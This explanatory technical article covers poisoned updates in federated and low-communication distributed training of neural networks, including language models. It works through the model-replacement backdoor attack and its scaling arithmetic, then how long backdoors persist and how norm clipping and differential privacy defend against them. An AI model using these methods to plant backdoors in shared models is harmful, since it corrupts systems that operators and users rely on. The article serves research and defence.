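# Poisoned updates and robust aggregation in averaged distributed training

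## How does averaged training work, and what can a dishonest participant do?

A neural network's parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the network makes few errors on example data. In averaged distributed training, several parties share this work. Each party trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the result to a coordinator, which averages the results into a new shared model. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

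Private data and slow connections led people to train this way. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed and named federated learning because phones hold text and photographs that would make good training material but that their owners may not want to upload. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Large language models normally train on thousands of tightly linked processors that exchange results at every step, which is impractical over slow connections between distant machines. Averaging only occasionally removes most of the traffic. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained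 over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Anyone with the hardware could join without approval.

In both settings, the coordinator works with numbers it did not compute. A participant who sends manipulated numbers can damage the shared model or plant behaviour in it that nobody else wanted.

### One round

Avent and colleagues divide a round of phone training into five steps. The server picks some devices, typically ones that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. It sends them the current model and a training program. Each device runs the program on its own data. The server collects and averages the results. It then applies the average to the shared model. They report that a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, out of a population of a million to ten billion, and that training typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

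The training program is usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of parameter change that raises the error fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. After some number of steps, the device's model differs slightly from the one it received.

Call the shared model at the start of the round $G$, the model that participant $i$ ends up with $L_i$, and the number of participants in the round $n$. The update of participant $i$ is the difference $u_i = L_i - G$, and the new shared model is

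$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0 and three participants train their copies of it to 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5. Their updates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean update is 0.3, so the new shared value is 2.3, which is also the mean of the three local values. Averaging updates always gives the same result as averaging models, because the $G$ subtracted in each update cancels the $G$ to which the mean update is added. The aggregation rule is the function that turns all the updates into one change to the shared model, and plain averaging is the simplest such rule.

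The average of two good neural networks can be arbitrarily bad, so it isn't obvious that this should work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated training is the favourable case because every participant starts each round from the same $G$.

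### Versions of the same rule

Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, differs from the formula above only in its weights: a participant with twice as many examples counts twice as much. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, also include a global learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves toward the average of the local ones. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and a learning rate $\eta$, the rule becomes

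$$G' = G + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i$$

and setting $\eta = 1$ and every $w_i = 1/n$ gives back the plain average.

*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) analysed the same procedure under the name local SGD, varying the number of local steps between averagings. The procedure is ordinary parallel training when machines take one step and average their gradients on every batch, and one-shot averaging when they average only once, at the end. The one-step case is useful because much of the theory of robust aggregation is about gradients. In that case, an update is the gradient multiplied by a small negative number, so an attacker who can move the average of either can move the average of the other.

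DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is the version that matters for language models. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each worker takes 500 local steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser, before any exchange. DiLoCo then averages the differences $G - L_i$, which are the workers' updates with the sign reversed. These are called pseudo-gradients because a second, "outer" optimiser treats their average as a gradient. With eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for training that synchronised at every step and used the same compute. The advantage does not last at every scale. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, report that quality falls as the number of workers or local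 steps grows.

If the outer optimiser is plain SGD, DiLoCo's outer step is federated averaging, and if the outer learning rate is also 1, the result is exactly the plain average of the models. Covenant-72B used this setup for most of its training, with 30 local steps a round and heavy compression of what each participant sent. Late in the run, its operators lowered the outer learning rate to 0.65. Douillard and colleagues got better results from an outer optimiser with momentum, which blends the current average with those of earlier rounds. With momentum, however, a corrupted average keeps pushing the model for some rounds after the attack.

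A dishonest participant can also falsify the numbers that determine its weight in the average. In federated averaging, a phone reports how many examples it trained on. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, the central synchroniser computes each worker's weight from the token and step counts that the worker reports. Relying on these reports is harmless when one company owns all the machines, but risky when the participants are strangers.

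### What the attacker controls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' threat model fits all of these versions. The attacker controls one or several participants, perhaps because malware has taken over their phones. It chooses their training data and how they train, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It can alter the resulting parameters directly before submitting them and change its approach from one round to the next. It does not control the aggregation rule or how the honest participants train.

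The attacker can also read every parameter of the model, because the server has to send it to participants for training. How often the attacker can act depends on the setting. Avent and colleagues note that with hundreds of millions of phones, the server is unlikely to pick the same device twice in one training run. A hospital in a consortium of ten, by contrast, takes part in every round.

In data poisoning, an attacker changes only the training examples and lets the training program run as designed, for instance by typing the same false sentence into an unmodified phone a thousand times a day. In update poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training process or the update it produces. Someone who replaces the keyboard's training code can submit any numbers they choose, including numbers that no amount of typing would produce.

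Poisoned data always reach the server as an altered update, so data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, and a defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against bad data. Manipulating updates directly seems to be much more effective. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested both attacks on a next-word predictor with 80,000 participants. Eight attackers who manipulated their updates could make the model produce the planted word half the time, while it took 400 attackers who could only alter their data. Avent and colleagues conjecture that update poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result. They also point out that many more people may be able to feed a system bad data than to tamper with its software.

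Attackers also differ in their goals. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse in general or stops the training from converging. A keyboard model poisoned this way would suggest nonsense to everyone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A keyboard with a backdoor might work as well as before, except that it suggests one particular brand when someone starts a sentence about which phone to buy. In image models, an unaltered image can trigger a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

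The two attacks call for different defences, because an operator who measures accuracy on ordinary inputs will notice the nonsense but will probably miss the brand name. The boundary between them is a little blurry. An attack that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of users is essentially untargeted, but it somewhat resembles a backdoor that favours that group.

### What makes honest and dishonest updates hard to tell apart

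Honest participants' updates differ, and how much they differ depends on the participants' data. Data are heterogeneous when their distribution differs from one participant to another (the literature often says non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed"). In examples from Avent and colleagues, kangaroos appear only in photographs from Australia or from zoos, and parked cars are covered in snow in only some parts of the United States. Some people also have far more data than others. Phone data are almost always heterogeneous, since each phone reflects one person's habits. An update far from all the others may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest person with unusual habits. Heterogeneity is less of a problem in language-model pretraining, because the coordinator can hand out random slices of one public dataset. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) rely on this in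 *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* when they assume that valid submissions will not vary much in size.

Privacy is a second difficulty, because a single update can reveal words that a user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) that some parameters of a keyboard model change only if the user has typed a particular word. They propose secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no single update. In its simplest form, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones hold the values 4, 7 and 1, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. The first and second phones share the number 30, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share 55. The first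 sends 4 + 30 + 12 = 46. The second sends 7 − 30 + 55 = 32. The third sends 1 − 12 − 55 = −66, which wraps round to 34. The server sees three random-looking numbers whose sum, 112, wraps round to the true total of 12, which is all that plain averaging needs. The protocol protects users from a curious server, but Bonawitz and colleagues assume in their analysis that users follow it honestly, so it does not protect the model from dishonest users. It also hinders any defence that has to inspect individual updates.

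Researchers model the worst case using a term from distributed computing, the Byzantine participant, which may submit anything, through malice or fault. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, consider $n$ participants of whom up to $f$ are Byzantine, and assume the Byzantine ones know the aggregation rule, see everyone else's submissions and work together. The definition includes faults because a broken machine can do as much harm as a hostile one. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, warn volunteer projects that any single participant can jeopardise the whole run "deliberately or by mistake". In runs that pay for contributions, people may also submit faulty work while trying in good faith to earn more.

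The Byzantine model assumes the worst about attackers, but theorems built on it can rely on favourable assumptions about honest participants. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, which fails when participants' data are heterogeneous. They also guarantee only convergence, and a model with a backdoor can still converge.

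### One participant is enough

Plain averaging cannot tolerate even one dishonest participant ($f = 1$). For example, suppose nine honest participants each submit an update of +1 for one parameter, and a tenth wants the average to be −50. The tenth submits −509, so the ten updates add up to −500 and the average is −50.

Nothing about −50 is special. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine participant can make the average equal any vector $U$ it likes. In the notation used here, participant $n$ submits

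$$u_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} u_i$$

and the honest updates cancel, in every parameter at once. Unequal weights do not help, because the attacker can divide by its own weight as long as that weight isn't zero, and the server can only set the right weight to zero if it already knows who the attacker is. A bigger crowd does not help either. With 999 honest updates of +1 the attacker has to send −50,999 instead of −509, and a larger number costs no more to send.

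The formula requires the attacker to know what the others submitted. In a federated round, a phone's owner normally can't see the other submissions and has to guess, so the average lands near the target instead of on it. The assumption is more realistic in open language-model runs. Participants in the system that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025 publish their pseudo-gradients to everyone, and the designers had to plan for people who copy someone else's submission before the round closes.

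A participant who only wants to wreck the run doesn't need a carefully targeted update. Lidin and colleagues describe a system that scores participants and drops those who score badly, but they acknowledge that a single oversized pseudo-gradient could disrupt the aggregate before the sender's score fell far enough to exclude them.

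## How can one participant replace the averaged model?

An attacker who knows everyone else's submission can make the plain average equal anything. A phone's owner doesn't know the other submissions, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed that late in training the honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so an attacker can often treat their sum as zero. In the attack they call model replacement, the attacker trains a copy of the model that does the normal job well and also contains a backdoor, multiplies the resulting update by a large enough number, and submits it. After averaging, the shared model is approximately the attacker's copy.

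### The arithmetic

Call the attacker's model $X$ and its update $u_a$. With $n$ participants in the round and a server learning rate $\eta$, plain averaging gives

$$G' = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\left(u_a + \sum_{\text{honest}} u_i\right)$$

The attacker wants $G'$ to equal $X$. Solving for its own update gives

$$u_a = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) - \sum_{\text{honest}} u_i \approx \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$$

The server divides every update by $n$ and multiplies it by $\eta$, and the factor $n/\eta$ cancels both. The approximation on the right omits the sum of the honest participants' updates, which the attacker can't see.

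Suppose a single weight has a shared value of 0.50, the attacker wants it to be 0.80, there are ten participants, and $\eta$ is 1. The attacker needs a change of +0.30, so it submits ten times that, +3.0. If the nine honest updates add up to zero, the average of all ten is +0.30 and the new shared value is 0.80. If the attacker had trained on poisoned data and submitted the resulting +0.30 without scaling it, the weight would have moved only to 0.53, which is why data poisoning is much less effective against averaging. With $\eta = 0.1$, the server would move only a tenth of the way toward the average, so the attacker would have to submit +30.

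Honest updates never cancel perfectly. If each of the nine honest participants submits +0.02, the ten updates add up to 3.18 and the weight becomes 0.818. In general, the shared model ends up at $X$ plus the honest participants' contribution to the average, $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}} u_i$. This contribution is small near convergence but large early in training, when the honest updates agree because they all move the model toward the same common patterns. The attacker therefore misses $X$ by more early in training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that the honest updates did not cancel in its experiments, and used a scale factor between 1 and the number of participants instead of the full number.

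The attacker may also choose the wrong scale. If it multiplies by 5 instead of 10, it submits +1.5 and the weight only reaches 0.65. In general, a factor of $\gamma$ moves the shared model a fraction $\gamma\eta/n$ of the way from $G$ to $X$. Because neural networks aren't linear, moving halfway need not give half the backdoor accuracy. In a word-prediction test where full replacement took a factor of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy and that larger ones did not ruin the model's accuracy on its main task. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know $n$ and $\eta$ exactly.

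An update of +3.0 stands out among honest updates of +0.02, and the direct defense against model replacement is to limit the size of each update. But Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that cooperating attackers can share the scaling. Three of them could submit +1.0 each instead of one submitting +3.0, which makes each malicious update less conspicuous.

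The derivation holds for any model $X$ the attacker has, with or without a backdoor. Kim and colleagues started with federated models that participants had trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake). A single attacker then replaced each model with one that lacked this training. Across four datasets, accuracy on the altered inputs fell from 11–52% to under 6%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same or rose in most cases. They acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to have the weaker model in advance, and show how a small group could produce one.

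### What happened in the experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, including cars and birds. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 participants, and the server picked ten at random each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of vertically striped walls. The second task was word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users as participants, who averaged 247 posts each. The server picked 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

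The scale factor was 100 in both tasks. In word prediction, this is the number of participants per round. On CIFAR-10 there were ten participants per round, but the server moved only a tenth of the way toward their average ($\eta = 0.1$ in the notation used here), so the factor was again $10/0.1 = 100$.

In the simplest experiment, one attacker took part in one round, and honest participants then continued training for another 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy, the share of trigger inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, jumped to almost 100% immediately after the attack and then declined gradually. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. Data poisoning without scaling failed to introduce the backdoor. The word predictor is right at most about 20% of the time on ordinary text, so just after the attack it produced the planted word far more reliably than it predicted ordinary words.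 When the attacker used one update to plant ten backdoor sentences, the model reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on each of them, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

They then varied how many participants the attacker controlled and measured backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who manipulated updates from 1% of the participants did as well as one who poisoned the data of 20%. For word prediction, the figures given earlier come from the paper's introduction, where an average backdoor accuracy of 50% takes eight participants with manipulated updates or 400 with poisoned data. The results section puts data poisoning at 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000. Either way, data poisoning needs at least fifty times as many participants. With random selection, the server would pick one of the eight about once in 100 rounds, so the 50% average probably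 comes more from isolated successful attacks than from continual ones.

Some details of the setup favoured the attacker. Only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature, and the CIFAR-10 backdoor test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the attack still succeeds when honest participants have similar pictures, but that the model loses the backdoor faster.

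An attacker can also make its updates look normal to a server that screens for anomalies. Krum, an aggregation rule designed to tolerate Byzantine participants, could even select the attacker's model outright.

### Why backdoors fade, and why some don't

After the attacker stops, the backdoor usually weakens as honest participants keep training, which researchers call forgetting. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this using a case in which the attacker has changed only one weight. If the model's fit to honest participants' data also depends on that weight, any round may push it back, so the attacker's change is less likely to survive with each round.

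In the example above, the attacker moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.80. Suppose training on honest data moves the weight back toward 0.50, closing a tenth of the gap each round. The weight goes to 0.77, then 0.743, and more than half of the attacker's change is gone after seven rounds. If no honest participant has data that involve the weight, it stays at 0.80 indefinitely.

This is almost literally what happens in the Reddit word predictor. About 94% of its parameters are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a participant only updates the embeddings of words in its own posts. A trigger made of rare words therefore relies on parameters that few participants update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors faded sooner if the trigger was a common phrase such as "like driving", or if the planted word was uncommon. They suggest that common phrases appear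 in honest participants' data, so honest updates overwrite the backdoor. Even "like driving Jeep", which has both weaknesses, worked for more than 20 rounds after a single attack. Similarly, the image backdoor triggered by a striped wall worked better than the one triggered by green cars, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in honest participants' data.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when the attack happens. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors introduced after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time, while those from the very early rounds disappeared quickly because the large honest updates of that period overwrote them. Backdoor accuracy can also recover after an initial drop, as it did on CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which find a backdoored model close to the shared one but surrounded by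 models without the backdoor. Honest training first moves away from that model, then often converges to another one that has the backdoor.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) generalized the use of rare inputs by introducing edge-case backdoors. These make a model misclassify inputs that look easy but are unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data, so honest participants have few examples that would correct the error.

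Later measurements of how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves vary widely. Zhang and colleagues trained a word predictor on Reddit posts from 8,000 simulated devices, ten per round, with a server that limited the size of updates. An ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy within 11 rounds of the attacker's departure and reached zero after 24. In another test, with 80 rounds of attack, the backdoor stayed above 50% for 78 rounds when the trigger was three common words, 54 when it was two and 32 when it was one. Zhang and colleagues also designed a more durable backdoor, which typically lasted two to five times as long as the ordinary one.

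Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, got a very different result on similar Reddit data. Their attackers controlled 10% of all participants and used model replacement for 200 rounds. Backdoor accuracy then stayed above 95% for the next 200 rounds, both in the word predictor and in a small language model that classified the sentiment of tweets. The two studies differ in several ways that should affect how long a backdoor lasts. Zhang and colleagues' attackers submitted at most about 1% of the updates, faced a limit on size, and used common phrases in the tests where backdoors vanished fastest. Dao and colleagues tested a much larger share of attackers against plain averaging, and their Reddit attack used an unusual sentence about pasta from Astoria. A backdoor's lifespan in rounds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the trigger, the length of the attack and the share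 of attackers.

Rare triggers don't always have the advantage. In Dao and colleagues' tests of plain averaging on handwritten characters, an edge-case backdoor stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack, against 48 for a fixed pattern of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern lasted 263 rounds and the edge-case backdoor 0. The 0 is a little misleading because the edge-case backdoor peaked at 50.5%, barely above the threshold. Two attacks that adapted their trigger to the current model lasted for essentially all of the 300 rounds observed on CIFAR-10.

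Measuring a backdoor's lifespan as the time until its accuracy falls below a threshold ignores the accuracy that remains. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that backdoors under federated averaging decayed rapidly while their accuracy was above 40%, but then survived at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. The most persistent one never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack, though by a 50% threshold its lifespan would have ended much earlier. A backdoor that works one time in five could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, or who wants to influence some of a keyboard's millions of users.

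Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate let attackers plant a backdoor faster but also let honest updates remove it faster, while a rate of 0.1 slowed both. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6. A low rate may not help much against a single scaled update, because the attacker can scale it up further, and the model then takes longer to recover.

### Can honest training be relied on to remove a backdoor?

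*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studied forgetting as a possible defence. Trainers in this setup take turns updating a model instead of averaging, so a malicious step takes full effect, much as it does after a successful model replacement.

They assume that the backdoor disappears only after $k$ honest steps in a row, and that a single malicious step restores it to full strength. If each step has probability $p$ of going to a malicious trainer, the expected number of steps until the backdoor is gone is

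$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{k}}{p\,(1-p)^{k}}$$

For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, they estimated that two malicious steps were enough to plant the backdoor and that 28 honest ones in a row would remove it. With these numbers, the formula gives about 32 steps to remove the backdoor if 1% of trainers are malicious, 181 if 10% are, and more than 500 million if half are. The assumption about full restoration favours the attacker, so the real times may well be shorter. But forgetting works much better against an attacker who leaves than against one who stays. In their experiment with 100 trainers, half of them malicious, the backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as with no honest trainers. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 80% in both cases.

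The analysis also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait until the last few steps, leaving no honest training to remove the backdoor. This is a concern when a run's schedule is published. A keyboard model that participants keep updating while it is in use has no last step, so honest participants have time to remove a backdoor, but attackers also have more chances to insert one.

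### How realistic is the attack?

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, consider model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice. They argue that it typically requires privileged access and precise control over aggregation. This seems too strong, because the attacker in the original experiments had no control over aggregation and the attack worked with an imprecise scale factor. They are more convincing when they say that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish through forgetting. A phone that the server picks only once can't renew its backdoor, and its owner can't choose to be picked near convergence.

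A better reason for doubt is that the basic attack depends on the server averaging updates without any defense. Dao and colleagues repeated the one-round scaled attack in 2025, with all the malicious participants acting in the same round. Under plain averaging, it succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. It almost never succeeded when the server limited the size of updates.

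They also found that published results on other backdoor attacks often relied on favourable conditions. In one attack, each malicious participant teaches the model a different fragment of the trigger. In the original experiments, the server picked all these participants together. When Dao and colleagues had the server pick them at random, success averaged 38% at the end of the attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on handwritten characters. The published code for another attack gave the poisoned images impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues fixed the error. However, their own assumption that an attacker controls 10% of all participants is generous to the attacker in a network of millions of phones.

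Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, tested how differences between participants' data affect backdoor attacks. In simulations where half of the participants in every round were malicious, they gave each participant data from fewer and fewer classes. As the data became more heterogeneous, the median success of the attacks fell and results varied more between trials. The researchers suggest that each participant's model learns strong peculiarities of its own data, which can overwhelm the trigger. But these peculiarities also make honest participants harder to tell from attackers.

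The biggest gap in the evidence is that these experiments used small models. The image classifier of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 2.7 million parameters and their word predictor had 10 million, so Covenant-72B is 7,200 times the size of the larger one. The models in Dao and colleagues' benchmark all had fewer than 20 million parameters, and the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested was a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The algebra of replacement is the same at any size because it applies to each weight separately, but experiments on small models can't establish how long the backdoor would last in a large one.

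Two papers from October 2026 suggest that larger models are not safe by default. *FedGraph* (2026) reports that current backdoor attacks remain highly effective when participants jointly fine-tune large language models, that is, continue training an existing model on their own data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The clean training did not remove the backdoor. When the trigger appeared, the 4-billion-parameter agent executed the attacker's command about 92% of the time, and success increased with model size. The experiment involved no averaging, and the poison was in the pretraining corpus rather than in one oversized update, so the result is weak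 evidence of how easily a participant could plant such a backdoor. It is still a reason not to count on later honest training to remove one.

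## How much protection comes from limiting the size of each update?

Model replacement works because plain averaging accepts an update of any length. Norm clipping takes this advantage away by shrinking long updates before the server averages them. The norm of an update, written $\|u\|$, is its length: the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries. If the server sets a limit $S$, clipping turns each update $u$ into

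$$\mathrm{clip}_S(u) = u\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{S}{\|u\|}\right)$$

The limit shrinks any update longer than $S$ to length $S$ without changing its direction, and leaves all other updates unchanged. For example, if $S = 1$, an update with entries 3 and 4 has length 5, so it shrinks to 0.6 and 0.8.

In the earlier example, an attacker wanted to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.80 and submitted +3.0 to an average of ten updates. With a limit of $S = 0.1$, the server cuts the +3.0 to +0.1, which moves the average by 0.01. Submitting +3,000 would have the same effect. The attacker needs at least 30 rounds to move the weight by 0.30, so a phone that the server picks only once can't move it that far. In general, $f$ attackers among $n$ participants can move the average by at most $fS/n$ per round, so three attackers working together would need at least ten rounds.

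These figures assume that honest participants do not change the weight. Suppose instead that honest training closes a tenth of the gap back to 0.50 each round, as in the earlier example of forgetting. An attacker who adds 0.01 a round can then raise the weight only to 0.60, where honest training removes 0.01 a round. The weight still reaches 0.80 on schedule if no honest participant has data that involve it. This difference explains a good part of the disagreement about how well clipping works.

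Normalising is stricter than clipping because it scales every update to the same length, stretching short updates as well as shrinking long ones. If honest updates have length 0.02 and the clipping limit is 0.1, an attacker can have five times the influence of an honest participant under clipping, but only equal influence under normalisation. The drawback is that a participant whose data the model already fits well submits a tiny, mostly random update, which the server scales up to full size. This matters less if honest updates have similar lengths, as Lidin and colleagues assume for their language-model runs.

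### Choosing the limit

The limit must be low enough to weaken malicious updates without shrinking honest ones too much. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, tested limits that were too low and too high on a model that detects malware in the network traffic of smart-home devices. A fixed limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy on the main task to 0%. With a limit of 10, the backdoor worked every time once attackers had poisoned at least 35% of their own data.

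A single limit is also unlikely to suit a whole run, because honest updates get shorter as training goes on. FLAME therefore sets each round's limit to the median length of that round's updates. If the lengths are 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 30, the limit is 1.0, and it stays at 1.0 if the attacker raises the 30 to 3,000. As long as most participants are honest, the median lies within the range of honest lengths. However, the server shortens nearly half of the updates in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

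Recent work varies this idea. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median update length from one round as the limit for the next, so attackers who made up the majority in one round could loosen the next round's limit. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) adds a second, smaller limit equal to the shortest update's length. It calculates lengths from compressed updates under cryptographic protection, so that the server can't easily infer the exact length of anyone's update. A fixed limit is simpler to combine with secure aggregation. As Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Hammer and Anvil*, the server can enforce it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let participants show that their updates are short enough without revealing them.

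Clipping can also help when the server by chance picks mostly attackers for a round. This can happen even if attackers are rare overall, and it defeats rules based on majorities. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) simulates attackers who behave honestly until they are in the majority and then try to return the model to its starting point. All the robust aggregation rules tested failed without clipping, and training succeeded once it was added, although the thesis acknowledges that other attacks might hurt clipped methods more than unclipped ones. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) clips the combined update for the same reason, and has the server do some training itself to make up for the honest progress that a strict limit removes.

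### An early success

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each. The server picked 30 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted images.

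Attackers made up either 3.3% of participants, about one attacker per round, or 0.33%, about one every ten rounds. Without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of attackers and declined when that share fell below 1%.

Sun and colleagues then tried limits of 3, 5 and 10 against an attacker who took part in every round, knew the limit and sent updates as large as it allowed. In most rounds, at least 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. With 30 participants, limits of 3 and 5 let the attacker move the average by about 0.10 and 0.17 per round, so a fairly small difference decided whether the defence worked. The researchers could find the right limit because they knew the backdoor and could measure its success, which an operator can't do for a backdoor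 it doesn't know about.

Adding a little random noise to the model made the limit of 5 effective, again without hurting ordinary accuracy much. The amount of noise is unclear because the text gives 0.025 as its variance, while a figure gives 0.025 as its standard deviation, which would make the noise about six times weaker.

### Noise and differential privacy

Noise helps because a backdoor may depend on small, precise changes to many weights, and random changes of similar size can drown them out. Differential privacy turns this into a guarantee. Researchers developed it to hide whether any particular person's data were part of a calculation. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private at the level of participants if, for any two groups of participants $P$ and $P'$ that differ in one member and any set $T$ of possible final models,

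$$\Pr[M(P)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(P')\in T] + \delta$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that no single participant can make much difference. Clipping makes this possible by ensuring that adding or removing one participant changes the sum of the updates by at most $S$, so the server can calculate the noise needed to hide that change. In the standard method, the noise is proportional to $S/\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes a design for banks and hospitals that uses the same fixed limit to calibrate the noise and to restrain Byzantine participants before a further robust aggregation step.

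To apply the definition to poisoning, let $T$ be the set of models that contain the backdoor. Suppose the model would have a 1% chance of containing it without the attacker. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker who joins can raise this to at most about 2.7%. But the guarantee weakens quickly as more attackers join. For $k$ attackers the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With five attackers it is about 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits their chance of success.

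Strong noise also lowers the model's ordinary accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a general defence based on differential privacy, it removed a backdoor from an image classifier but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 78.9%. A word predictor's accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.9%, and the backdoor still worked 14% of the time. Sun and colleagues chose to use much less noise than meaningful privacy would require. Differential privacy formally guarantees very little at that level, so their evidence for this "weak" version is that it worked in an experiment.

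### A certificate for single predictions

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a different kind of guarantee in *CRFL* (certifiably robust federated learning). The server averages the updates, clips the parameters of the resulting model and adds noise to them before the next round. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions for each input. If the vote is clear enough, the server can certify that training on clean data would have given the same prediction, as long as the attackers' trigger is smaller than a certain radius.

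The proof first shows that a small change to some training data moves the averaged model only a little, and that noise makes this model hard to distinguish from one trained on clean data. It then shows that if a clear majority of noisy copies of one model make the same prediction, a majority of noisy copies of the other make it too.

Suppose $R$ attackers act together in one round, all with the same settings. Let $a$ be the product of an attacker's weight in the average, its scale factor, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its training examples. For the settings in the experiments, the radius is very nearly

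$$r = \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,a}\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1-\left(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}$$

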